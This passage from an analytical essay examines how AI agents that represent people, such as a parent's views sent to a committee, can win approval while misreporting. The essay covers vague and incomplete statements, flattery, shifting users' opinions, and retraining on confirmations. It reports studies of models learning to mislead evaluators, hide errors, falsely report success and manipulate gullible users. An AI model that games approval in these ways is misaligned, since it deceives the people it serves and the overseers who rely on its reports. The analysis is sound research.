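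Each persona had named the one rule it most wanted. Personas later found that rule in their own group's policy 90% of the time and in the policy of a group they had not joined 69% of the time. When they rated how well each policy represented their perspective, they gave their own group's an average of 4.65 out of 5 and the other group's 3.97.

Some of this overlap was real, since 916 of the 1,000 policies required a human to approve certain actions. But a persona's recognition of its favourite rule was little evidence that its own agent had put it there, because recognition was only 1.3 times as likely in the persona's own group as in another.

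Anthis and colleagues therefore switched to dividing a budget among four priorities, which forces a choice because more money for one means less for the others. They could then measure the distance between two budgets without asking whether anyone was satisfied. They added up the differences between the two budgets on each priority, halved the total and subtracted the result from 100. For example, a persona that wanted 40, 30, 20 and 10% and got 25% for each priority would score 80, because the differences add up to 40.

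In one experiment with 6,000 discussions, personas' preferred budgets scored an average of 75.0 against their own group's budget and 68.8 against those of other groups on the same topic. The gap is modest, but the budgets do include the amounts that Forer found missing from the personality sketch. Similarly, the parent's representative could ask the parent to choose among the three laws instead of approving a sentence about balance.

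The researchers then recruited Americans online, using quotas to match the population, and analysed data from 746 of them. Each person went through three processes in random order, with a randomly chosen AI safety topic for each. In one, an agent interviewed them and spoke for them in a discussion with other agents. In another, they joined the discussion themselves, alongside four AI agents. In the third, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the budget alone. Their average satisfaction was 6.9 out of 10 when an agent represented them, 7.6 when they took part directly and 6.1 with the single system.

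Participants also rated, from 1 to 10, how accurately their agent had represented their opinions and whether it had said things they wouldn't say. They generally found their agent accurate and rarely felt it had said such things. These ratings are encouraging, but they are still a form of approval, and the interview had only three questions. Comparing the agent's arguments with the preferred budget each participant wrote down before the process began would be a stronger test of accuracy.

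People's accuracy ratings also explained almost none of the gap in satisfaction between being represented and taking part directly. A developer who tracked only satisfaction could therefore miss a change in actual or perceived accuracy.

One result suggests that people do not always prefer a bland representative. The experiment varied how cooperative the agents were, and participants with less cooperative agents, which tended to argue more assertively for them, were more favourable to being represented. One participant complained that their agent had been "steamrolled". People may value firmness when they can see others arguing against them. A parent reviewing a single statement at home does not see anyone arguing back, so the result may not apply to ratification.

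### Leaving things out

A representative can also win approval by omitting the part of a position that the parent is most likely to dispute. The accurate statement in the earlier example contained three claims: the parent opposes a blanket ban, under-15s should stay off a listed set of the most harmful services, and parents should decide about the rest. Suppose the parent would accept these claims as worded with probabilities of 95%, 80% and 90%. Suppose also that their objections are independent and that one objection is enough for them to reject the whole statement.

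| Claims included | Chance of confirmation |
|---|---|
| All three | 68% |
| No blanket ban, and parents decide | 86% |
| No blanket ban | 95% |

Every version is true, and the shortest is quite specific. But a committee that reads only "I oppose a blanket ban" may count the parent among those who want no new law at all, because the statement omits the parent's view that the worst services should be off limits.

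Omissions are probably harder to spot than false claims. The parent can see a wrong word on the page, but to catch an omission they have to remember a reservation that the text doesn't mention. Some people do, like the Habermolt users who asked their agents to mention a second position. Of the nine corrections that users saved after asking for a rewrite, two included substantial additions that the users had typed themselves, so even after the rewrite, those two opinions had left out things that mattered to them.

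A representative can also leave out whole topics. Low and Duys point out that the agent decides what to ask its user, and Habermolt's agents also choose which debates to join. Suppose there are ten questions, and the parent would confirm 95% of the representative's statements on six of them and 50% on the other four, where their views are unusual. The representative's expected confirmation rate is 77% if it answers all ten questions and 95% if it skips those four, even though its statements are no more accurate.

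Whether learning favours this depends on how the reward treats silence. Let a confirmation earn 1, a rejection cost *c* and silence earn 0. A statement with probability *p* of being confirmed then earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only if

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

If rejections carry no penalty, the representative gains by answering every question. If the penalty for a rejection is twice the reward for a confirmation, the representative gains by skipping every question on which its chance of approval is below two-thirds, including the four difficult ones. A developer who selects versions by their confirmation rate also favours versions that skip those questions, even if no individual rejection carries a penalty.

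Cursor's code editor shows this can happen in practice. Its simplified reward corresponds to *c* = 1/3, so the model learned to make no suggestion below a 25% threshold. The equivalent for a representative would be to overuse Habermolt's sentence "I don't have a clear position on this". That sentence is honest when the notes are empty, but a reward that penalizes rejection also makes it a safe way to avoid a difficult question.

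The comparison with Cursor has limits, because a programmer who gets no suggestion can still write the code, while a parent may never learn that a debate took place. Anyone who reports a representative's confirmation rate should therefore also report how many of the committee's questions the representative answered and which ones it skipped.

### When the principal's own view is vague

Some people have vague opinions, and a representative that made them sound definite would also be inaccurate. Suppose the parent hasn't decided between the full ban and the Senate's version but is sure there should be a new law. An accurate statement would allow either option and rule out having no new law. "Any new rules should strike a sensible balance" is too vague because it doesn't rule that out, and "I support the Senate's version" is too definite, since the parent is still considering the full ban.

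The representative should therefore aim to be as vague as the principal is. An accurate report that someone is undecided can even be informative. If only 20% of parents were torn between those two laws, a confirmed statement that a parent is torn would carry 2.3 bits, more than twice as much as a firm opinion that half of all parents share.

Measures against vagueness can lead a representative to overstate its principal's view. Habermolt's ban on hedging helps when a principal has a clear view but distorts the position of someone who is torn. Fell's agents similarly often took a strong position where their principals took a mild one.

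A learning system could easily misread such cases, as Habermolt users' corrections show. The user who asked to change "always" to "generally" also added that the exceptions should be narrow ones for national security. "Generally" alone makes the claim vaguer because it leaves unclear when the rule applies, but naming the exceptions makes the claim more precise again. If a representative recorded only that the user approved the softer version, it might learn to put "generally" into every statement and leave out the exceptions.

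One can check whether a vague statement is accurate by asking the parent to choose among the committee's options before they see the statement. If they choose the Senate's version straight away, the statement has left out something they could have told the committee. If they hesitate, or choose differently when the question is reworded, their own view is probably vague.

A parent may also have a firm view but choose to state it vaguely, perhaps to leave room for negotiation or avoid a quarrel with the neighbours. A representative should respect that choice, and the committee should record the parent's position as undisclosed rather than count the statement as support for any of the three options.

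## Flattering statements and statements that change the principal's view

A stance statement is flattering if it credits the principal with better motives, more knowledge or more consistency than they have shown. A vague statement wins approval because it gives the principal little to reject, but a flattering one can be specific and still win approval, because the principal likes how it portrays them.

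A representative is supposed to repeat its principal's opinions, so agreement alone isn't flattery. Jain and colleagues distinguish between chatbots that mirror a user's viewpoint too closely and chatbots that affirm the user's positive self-image too readily. Only the second is a fault in a representative. Deserved credit isn't flattery either, so if a parent has read the research on teenagers and social media, it's fair to say so.

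### The right position for the wrong reason

Suppose the parent told the representative that they oppose a blanket ban because their child's football team arranges lifts in a group chat on one of the services. The representative writes, "I oppose a blanket ban. Having studied the evidence, I believe teenagers have a right to take part in public debate." The position is correct, but the parent never gave that reason, and it makes them seem better informed and more high-minded than they were in the interview.

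If the committee only counts who opposes the ban, the false reason does no damage. It matters once members start bargaining over exceptions.

| Proposed exception to the ban | What the statement suggests | What the parent would say |
|---|---|---|
| Under-15s may use private messaging but not public feeds | The parent still objects, because teenagers are shut out of public debate | Accepts, because the group chat survives |
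| Under-15s may post on public forums but not use private messaging | The parent accepts | Still objects, because the group chat is gone |

A committee that trusted the statement would offer the parent the wrong exception. Accuracy depends on what a reader can predict from a statement, so this one is accurate about the blanket ban and misleading about both compromises. A parent who skims the draft may check only the position, find it correct and approve the statement.

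False consistency can mislead a committee in a similar way. "I have always opposed bans like this" suggests that the parent won't change their mind, when they did so last month. The representative's notes may not prevent this mistake. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots go along with users who wrongly claim to have told them something. On a scale where 100 means that the model always resists, GPT-4o-mini scored 68 without a memory system and between 22 and 27 with one. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 26 without memory and between 14 and 17 with it. Both models are old, and another language model did the scoring. Still, if a parent says "as I told you in the spring, I've always been against this", the representative could write a statement to that effect even if its notes contain no record of it.

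### Approving a better version of oneself

Even without an AI's help, people shade their answers in their own favour, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. For example, more people tell interviewers that they voted than actually did. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) cites economics research which holds that people value seeing themselves as generous, honourable and moral, and so are likely to seek out conversations that support this picture. When an AI representative drafts the flattering answer, the principal only has to approve it, rather than think it up as a survey respondent does.

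People accept flattering errors about themselves. In *Depolarizing American voters*, researchers secretly altered survey answers so that participants appeared more open towards competing candidates. Participants noticed and corrected only a few of the changes. The researchers had, in effect, told participants that they were open-minded, and thought the result might have been different if they had called them "wishy-washy".

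The closest evidence on representatives comes from writing assistants. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 British adults about three political propositions each. The writers rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. An AI model then wrote a paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the writer's paragraph, and the writer edited it until it reflected their opinion. Writers left 77% of the AI paragraphs unchanged, and in 63% of cases they preferred the AI paragraph to their own. In about half of those cases, they said it reflected their opinion better.

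A separate group of 10,017 readers then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written some of them. The main comparison excluded AI paragraphs that writers had liked less than their own, so it covers text the writers had more or less approved. On scales from 0 to 100, readers rated the AI paragraphs 23.4 points more informative than the writers' own. The AI paragraphs also made the writers seem better educated, 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme. Perceived confidence rose most for writers whose own paragraphs had seemed least confident. The increase was 18.3 points at the tenth percentile of confidence and 2.6 at the ninetieth, so readers had more trouble telling hesitant people from confident ones.

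Many people struggle to put their views into words, so some of the gain in clarity, which writers welcomed, probably came from the AI paragraph expressing what they really thought. But most writers said they did not want AI to make their views seem more extreme, and then approved paragraphs that did.

Röttger and colleagues tried three ways to reduce this. Warning writers about the distortions changed neither how often they edited the text nor how often they preferred it. Instructing the AI model to preserve the writer's stance had no significant effect. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) similarly found that models alter the meaning of a text even when asked for minimal edits. In the third method, the model wrote several paragraphs, and a program trained on readers' ratings picked the one whose apparent stance was closest to the stance it predicted for the writer's own paragraph.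 This cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4.

It also made the paragraphs less popular, with writers preferring the AI version to their own in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. A developer who kept whichever version won more approval would have discarded the more faithful one. The selected paragraphs also made writers seem less clear, confident and knowledgeable, so the drop does not necessarily mean that writers had come to like looking extreme. Röttger and colleagues found that these impressions tend to rise and fall together, which makes it hard to remove the exaggeration and keep the polish.

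The exaggeration may also give a statement more weight with a committee. In a game with real money, readers could entrust up to 20 pence to a paragraph's writer. They entrusted 2.5 pence more for AI-written paragraphs than for human-written ones when the AI had changed the impression of the writer a lot, and 0.6 pence more when it had changed that impression only a little. The heavily distorted paragraphs were also more persuasive than human writing, but the lightly distorted ones were not significantly more persuasive.

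### How users rate flattery

Chatbots offer more direct evidence on whether flattery wins approval, although they give advice rather than speak for anyone. Cheng and colleagues use the term "social sycophancy" for affirming the user as a person, including their actions and self-image. A chatbot can do this while disagreeing with what the user literally said, for example by answering "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you".

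Cheng and colleagues found that, across 11 models, chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then had 800 participants discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that disapproved of their actions. After eight rounds, those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot were about one point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been in the right, and were less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more likely to want to use it again. Participants often called sycophantic chatbots "objective" or "fair". If the parent judges a flattering representative the same way, they will see no reason to check its statements more closely.

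The experiment had no neutral chatbot, so it can't separate the appeal of praise from the sting of disapproval. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, included a chatbot with no special instructions. They created four personas from one model, GPT-5.4-mini:

- The objective persona had instructions to judge claims on their merits, disagree respectfully and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good argument.
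- The baseline had no persona instructions.
- The soft-sycophantic persona looked for reasons why the user might be right, and raised concerns gently.
- The hard-sycophantic persona put agreement and validation ahead of accuracy, and gave way when the user pushed back.

Naveed and Fain first tested the personas without participants. All four did about equally well on general knowledge questions with no user opinion attached. But they differed enormously in another test, in which a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong or alternative answer after the model had answered a question.

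| Persona | General knowledge accuracy | Accuracy after pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% |

The two columns use different sets of questions, so only differences within a column are meaningful. The instructions left the model's knowledge intact and changed how readily it abandoned a correct answer.

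Next, 200 people each discussed three topics with one of the personas, including whether social media companies should moderate content more strongly. On five-point scales, participants gave the objective persona an average of 3.66 for respect, against 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic one. Satisfaction averaged 3.76 for the objective persona and 4.41 for the baseline, while trust averaged 3.73 and 4.26. The objective persona also seems to have unsettled people more often, as participants' confidence in their opinion fell in 13.9% of discussions with it and 3.6% of those with the baseline.

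In a second study, 198 people wrote two emails each and revised them after feedback from a persona. The objective persona's users added about 15 words per email on average, compared with 7 to 9 for the others. The objective persona's honesty lowered its ratings, and the final emails didn't differ detectably in quality across personas, although Naveed and Fain note that the emails may have been too easy to reveal a benefit from honesty.

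Neither sycophantic persona got significantly better ratings than the baseline for respect, satisfaction or trust, which suggests that more flattery doesn't always win more approval. The baseline was already quite sycophantic. It agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark where a neutral model would score about 50%. People seem to dislike the absence of sycophancy more than they enjoy extra sycophancy. With about 50 people per persona, though, the study could have missed a small preference.

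This suggests that learning from approval would favour a representative's move from the objective style to the baseline, because ratings rise. Beyond that point, ratings would provide little incentive to flatter more, but no deterrent either. Between the baseline and the hard-sycophantic persona, accuracy under pressure fell by 51 percentage points, while users' ratings barely changed.

Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and ratings in separate tasks, so they can't tell whether participants would knowingly have preferred wrong answers. Their instructions also changed both the personas' warmth and their tendency to agree. Cheng and colleagues varied these separately in another experiment and found that sycophantic content affected how right people felt, but a warm or neutral tone made no difference. The personas are only loosely comparable to a representative, because the objective persona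 annoyed people by disputing their opinions, which a representative doesn't need to do. It only has to report the parent's worry about lifts to football without turning it into a principle. Nobody has tested whether principals give representatives lower ratings for reporting this way.

### Statements that become true

All these statements misreport the principal's view when they are written. Some later become accurate because the principal reads them and comes to agree. People form many of their preferences while answering questions, so some change is normal, but experiments show that software can steer it.

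In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant's opinion showed up in their posts, and in a survey afterwards their own opinions had shifted too.

Later work found the same effect with autocomplete, which suggests the next few words as people type. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman, reports two experiments with 2,582 participants. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Participants' attitudes moved towards the position the suggestions favoured. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions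 shift societal attitudes* adds that warning participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift, and that the suggestions had a stronger effect than reading ready-made arguments. The researchers' explanation is that people who accept the suggestions are in effect writing the biased view themselves.

If so, a parent who only reads and confirms a statement may be less affected than these writers were. A parent who rewrites the draft would be more like those writers.

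To study how this happens, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. Suggestions appeared after a pause of about two seconds, often before the writer had worked out what to say. Writers then spent their effort judging the suggestion and building on it. A topic was more likely to appear in an essay if the writer had seen suggestions about it, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. The writers still felt fully in control, because they could have changed anything. A parent asked to ratify a draft is in much the same position if the first thing they see is the finished version.

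Conversation can also change people's opinions. Rathje, Ye and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, as described by Hedrih (2026) in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, participants discussed gun control with a chatbot that validated their view, one that challenged it or one without special instructions, while a control group talked about cats and dogs. The second covered abortion, immigration and healthcare. Across the experiments, sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and challenging ones did the opposite. People who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

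The third experiment separated validation from facts. Some chatbots only validated or disagreed, while others gave facts for one side. The one-sided facts accounted for the change in attitudes, and the validation accounted for people's enjoyment. A representative could combine the two in a single statement, where the compliment would help win the confirmation and the selected facts would move the parent's opinion towards the statement.

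Naveed and Fain, by contrast, found no difference between personas in how often people changed their opinions, which happened in about 37% of discussions. Their study was much smaller, and their topics, such as single-use plastics, were less divisive than abortion. They also counted any change, whereas Rathje and colleagues measured whether attitudes became more extreme.

False reports of a person's own earlier answers can have a lasting effect on their attitudes. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) secretly reversed some of the participants' answers to political questions. Some participants only verified the altered answers, while others also gave arguments for them. Participants corrected about half of the alterations. When they rated the same issues again a week later, their attitudes had shifted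 towards the false answers, and the shift was considerably larger among those who had argued for them. Strandberg's *The malleability of political attitudes* also identifies this kind of reasoning as an important part of how such changes happen.

If the parent misses an error in a statement during ratification, asking them to explain why they agree with it may help to convince them of it. The question might catch careless approval, but it would be safer to ask for the parent's reasons before they see the draft.

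Memory changes as well. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, participants who overlooked an alteration to one of their answers about what they remembered later gave an answer different from their original one 70% of the time, nearly always in the direction of the alteration. For unaltered answers, the figure was 19%. So a parent may sincerely say that they always held the view in the statement. But the Argentine experiment by Rieznik and colleagues found no such effect on voting intentions.

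A representative that learns from approval could come to exploit such changes. Suppose the parent would confirm "I support a list of harmful services" 60% of the time, but 80% of the time after approving an earlier statement that mentioned the list. If training rewards each confirmation separately, it doesn't reward the earlier statement for the later increase. But if the developer selects the version with the highest confirmation rate over several months, a version that moves its principals towards easily predicted opinions has an advantage. This is an inference, and no experiment has tested it in representatives.

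### Telling influence from deliberation

A change of mind does not prove manipulation. In the budget experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people's allocations moved about as much when they joined the discussion themselves as when an agent spoke for them. The parent might learn about the French Senate's bill from the representative, think it over and sensibly prefer the bill to their old position.

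The parent's continued support for the list some weeks later also doesn't prove that they deliberated well. Strandberg and colleagues misreported people's own answers to them, and the resulting attitudes lasted a week, so a view can last even if it was formed badly.

One difference is how the representative describes the parent's earlier views. "You told me you oppose a blanket ban. The Senate has proposed a list of harmful services, which we haven't discussed" gives the parent something new to consider and leaves their earlier view intact. "You support a list of harmful services" presents the new idea as something they already believed. The parent has less reason to argue with the second statement because it looks like a record of their own opinion.

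A representative can also mislead by choosing which true facts to mention. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) argues that evidence chosen to fit a belief will raise the confidence of even a perfectly rational person. Suppose the parent thinks there is a 60% chance that a list would work better than a ban, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The representative mentions three studies that favour the list, and the parent assumes that each is twice as likely to turn up if the list is better than if it isn't. The odds rise to 1.5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 12 to 1, or 92%. But if the representative searched only for favourable studies and would have found three either way, the parent should still put the chance at 60%. In honest deliberation, the parent would also hear the best evidence against the list, or at least learn how the representative chose the studies.

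A developer can measure how much a draft influences whether parents confirm it. The developer gives a large group of parents who have no view on the list the same arguments for and against it, then randomly assigns each parent a draft that either supports or opposes it. If 60% of both groups then support the list, that support reflects the parents' own judgement. If support is 80% in one group and 35% in the other, the choice of draft has shifted opinion by 45 percentage points, and a committee should not treat those confirmations as independent support.

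The only way to see whether an individual parent's view has changed is to record it before they read the draft, though this doesn't prevent the draft from influencing them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI system's answer and could revise their own. They changed their answer on about 33% of the trials where the system disagreed with them, and on 0.3% of those where it agreed. The researchers could measure this influence only because participants had answered first. With a similar record, a representative could send the committee the parent's positions from before and after reading the draft, along with any reason the parent gives for the change.

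## How approval can rise while accuracy falls

Vague, incomplete and flattering statements can all win a principal's confirmation without telling a committee what the principal thinks. Learning from confirmations makes a representative produce more of them if four premises hold:

1. The representative shifts towards the kinds of statement that its principal confirms.
2. Principals confirm some empty or inaccurate statements more often than accurate, specific ones.
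3. The representative can find those statements.
4. No other signal offsets the pull towards them.

A developer can make the first premise false by keeping confirmations out of the learning process, so the argument applies only to systems that learn from approval. Developers have reasons to build such systems. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that users' ratings are free, unlike paid annotators, and that satisfied users bring in business. Even a developer that never trains on confirmations may choose between versions of a system by how much users approve of them. OpenAI used approval in this way with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

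### Ten rounds of retraining

In the earlier worked example, 70% of specific statements were accurate, and parents confirmed 90% of the accurate ones and 30% of the inaccurate ones. Parents therefore confirmed 72% of specific statements overall, and by Bayes' rule a confirmed specific statement is accurate with probability 0.875. We can extend the example with vague statements, which parents confirm 95% of the time. A committee predicting whether a parent would vote yes or no can only guess from a vague statement, so it is right half the time.

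At first, 20% of the statements are vague. Out of 1,000 statements:

| | Submitted | Confirmed | Committee predicts the vote correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 200 | 190 | 95 |
| Specific | 800 | 576 | 504 |
| Total | 1,000 | 766 | 599 |

The confirmation rate is 76.6%, and the committee is right about 599 of the 766 confirmed statements, or 78.2%.

The developer then retrains the representative to imitate the statements that parents confirmed. Of those, 190 out of 766 were vague, so 24.8% of the next round's statements are vague. Each round multiplies the ratio of vague to specific statements by 0.95 / 0.72, or about 1.32. Over ten rounds the ratio grows sixteenfold, from 1:4 to 4:1, and the totals become:

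| | Submitted | Confirmed | Committee predicts the vote correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 800 | 760 | 380 |
| Specific | 200 | 144 | 126 |
| Total | 1,000 | 904 | 506 |

For any share *v* of vague statements,

confirmation rate = 0.95*v* + 0.72(1 − *v*),

correct predictions = [0.5 · 0.95*v* + 0.875 · 0.72(1 − *v*)] / confirmation rate.

| Rounds of retraining | Vague statements | Confirmation rate | Correct predictions from confirmed statements |
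|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 76.6% | 78.2% |
| 5 | 50% | 83.5% | 66.2% |
| 10 | 80% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| 15 | 94% | 93.6% | 51.7% |

The parents are just as careful in the last round as in the first. A committee could discard every vague statement and still be right 87.5% of the time, but after ten rounds it would have only 144 usable statements per thousand, down from 576. Knowing how parents in general vote would also help. If 70% of them oppose the ban and the committee assumes that the author of every vague statement does too, its accuracy falls only from 83% to 73%.

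The table also assumes that the specific statements never improve. Parents confirm accurate ones three times as often as inaccurate ones, so retraining might also remove errors. If retraining favors each kind of statement in proportion to how often parents confirm it, the committee's predictions improve at first, reaching 84% accuracy after three rounds. By then few errors are left, but parents still confirm vague statements slightly more often than accurate ones (95% against 90%), so accuracy starts to fall. It drops below its starting point after 14 rounds and reaches 67% after 30. A developer who checked accuracy for only the first few rounds would conclude that training on confirmations worked.

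The same learning procedure makes the representative more accurate if parents dislike vagueness. Suppose they confirm only 60% of vague statements, and the quality of the specific ones again stays fixed. Each round then multiplies the ratio of vague to specific statements by 0.60 / 0.72, or about 0.83, and after ten rounds only 4% of statements are vague. The confirmation rate rises from 69.6% to 71.5%, and correct predictions rise from 81.0% to 86.3%. Since the confirmation rate rises in both cases, a developer can't tell from the rise whether accuracy is improving or declining.

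### Attentive principals

People might reject empty statements, because they know their own opinions and may care how the committee votes. The closest evidence is about people paid by researchers to judge a model's answers carefully.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training a model on people's judgements. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs, using rewards that approximated human approval. The rewards for answers came from models trained on people's ratings, and the rewards for programs came from the two simplest tests of whether the code worked.

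Evaluators then judged answers written before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer about a story and could consult the text. Ten programming students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Wen and colleagues had dropped careless candidates during a trial phase and paid evaluators more for correct judgements.

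Approval rose in all three versions of the experiment, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved, rose sharply. The last column shows the highest diagnostic value an approval could have at that rate, assuming evaluators approved every correct answer.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | False-positive rate | Largest possible *D* |
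|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 2.44 → 1.54 |
| Stories, general chatbot ratings | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 2.14 → 1.42 |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 3.38 → 2.09 |

Evaluators tried as hard as before. They used the full three minutes on the stories both times and spent slightly longer on the trained models' programs. But the trained models' wrong answers were harder to catch. These answers included invented statistics and consistently supported one option, whereas the untrained model's answers were sometimes contradictory. The faulty programs were harder to read and passed the simple tests that evaluators tended to write.

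Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness as the reward. The models gave more correct answers, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the stories, evaluators often chose "unsure" because the explanations, which did not affect the reward, were unconvincing.

A later critique casts doubt on how far these results apply to normal training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The model that supplied the reward never saw the stories, so it could reward an answer only for sounding right. When they reran the original set-up, the trained model chose the same option about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

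Chandna and colleagues then repeated the version with general chatbot ratings, using a newer model and giving both models the full stories. The reward rose during training, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model, whose instructions the code had cut short in roughly a third of cases.

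In a reply published in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues said that many developers shorten texts in this way, and that people with little time can't check a long source either. These points support the claim that such a situation can occur, but their paper had presented it as ordinary practice. The experiment is best read as evidence of what happens when a model has little chance of being right and the reward doesn't reflect whether it is.

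A representative with thin notes is like a model with a shortened story. It can't report what the parent thinks about the ban, but it can learn which sentences parents like. A representative with detailed notes can be accurate, and the parent, unlike the reward model in the experiment, knows the right answer. The replication gives some reason to expect that training on confirmations would then improve accuracy, at least at first. The risk that the representative learns to please parents instead is greatest on topics the interview didn't cover.

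### Finding the statements that win

A representative can't learn to submit statements it never writes. If its developer has trained it to be honest and instructed it to be clear, one might therefore expect it never to learn that vague statements win approval.

The experiments by Williams and colleagues suggest that discovery is easy. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that its developer had trained to be safe and that behaved well in nearly all their tests. Other language models played the users and rated its replies, and the researchers repeatedly retrained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations. The procedure did not search for ways to exploit users and relied on random variation in the chatbot's replies. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds. It took different forms in four settings:

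- In therapy-style conversations, the chatbot learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs, steal or commit violence.
- When a booking failed, it learned to tell the user that the booking had succeeded. Users could not see the error message and gave worse ratings when the chatbot mentioned it.
- When users were unsure about trying something harmful, it learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- On political questions, it learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user seemed to hold, however extreme.

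For a representative, agreeing with the user is no fault, but turning the parent's mild opposition to the ban into outrage would be.

Williams and colleagues also tested whether a careful majority of users would prevent this. In the therapy setting, they made only some users "gameable". These users rewarded harmful encouragement and were described as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans while advising everyone else properly. It did so even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

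One model that speaks for many principals could behave the same way. Its notes might record that one parent questions every draft and another approves them within seconds. It would then write specific statements for attentive parents and vague ones for hurried parents. If 2% of parents received only vague statements, the committee's overall accuracy would fall by about one percentage point, which a developer might never notice.

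The researchers designed these simulated users to reward bad behaviour. The experiments show what a model learns if some users reward such behaviour, but not how many real people do. The models are also old and small, although similar behaviour emerged in the largest, which had 27 billion parameters. In one respect, a representative can find ways to win approval more easily, since language models already write vague statements without encouragement.

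A few vague statements that parents like can matter even if parents dislike most vagueness. Shapira and colleagues, whose covariance result describes which traits spread under training, note that a few very highly rewarded responses can come to dominate as optimisation gets stronger, even if similar responses score badly. In the case where parents confirm 60% of vague statements, suppose that nine in ten vague statements win approval about 56% of the time, while one in ten uses a phrasing that wins it 98% of the time. With the same retraining, the share of vague statements first falls from 20% to 14% in four rounds, then climbs to 36% after ten rounds and 92% after twenty. Almost all of the vague statements then use that phrasing.

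### What principals cannot see

A parent who reads every word of a statement still doesn't see the notes behind it or how the committee will interpret it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses training on feedback from people who see only part of what a system does.

In the main example, an assistant installs software while the user reads a log. The assistant can hide error messages. If the log shows no error, the user has to guess whether the assistant skipped the step or tried it, failed and hid the error. A user who thinks hiding is unlikely rates the clean log above one with an error, so the assistant learns to hide errors.

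Let *G* be the true value of what happened and *G*ₒ the value that the person expects from what they can see. The difference splits into two kinds of error:

- The overestimation error is *E*⁺ = max(0, *G*ₒ − *G*).
- The underestimation error is *E*⁻ = max(0, *G* − *G*ₒ).

A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to another policy if its average *E*⁺ and average *G*ₒ are both higher. People overestimate it more, and it looks better to them. The definition doesn't require any intention to deceive. A policy shows *overjustification* relative to another policy if its average *E*⁻ and average *G* are both lower. People underestimate it less, but correcting their underestimates makes the result worse. Lang and colleagues compare this with a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked, which leaves no time to plan what to do next.

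They prove that these are the only two ways for such training to go wrong, provided that the same events always look the same to the person. Compare the policy that looks best with the policy that is best, and suppose that neither is both. The argument takes three steps:

1. The policy that looks best has a higher average *G*ₒ and a lower average *G*, so the gap between appearance and truth, *G*ₒ − *G*, is larger for it.
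2. That gap always equals *E*⁺ − *E*⁻. For it to be larger, *E*⁺ must be higher or *E*⁻ must be lower.
3. A higher *E*⁺ together with the higher *G*ₒ is deceptive inflation. A lower *E*⁻ together with the lower *G* is overjustification.

Let *G* be the chance that the committee predicts the parent's vote correctly. Suppose *G* is 85% with the specific statement, and the parent estimates it correctly. When the parent reads the vague statement, "a sensible balance", they imagine the balance they would strike themselves and estimate *G* at 90%, when it is actually 50%. A representative trained on the parent's judgement switches to the vague statement. The overestimation error rises from 0 to 40 percentage points, which is deceptive inflation. Overjustification would be padding the statement with quotations from the interview, which reassures the parent that the representative listened but leaves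 the committee with a page to read.

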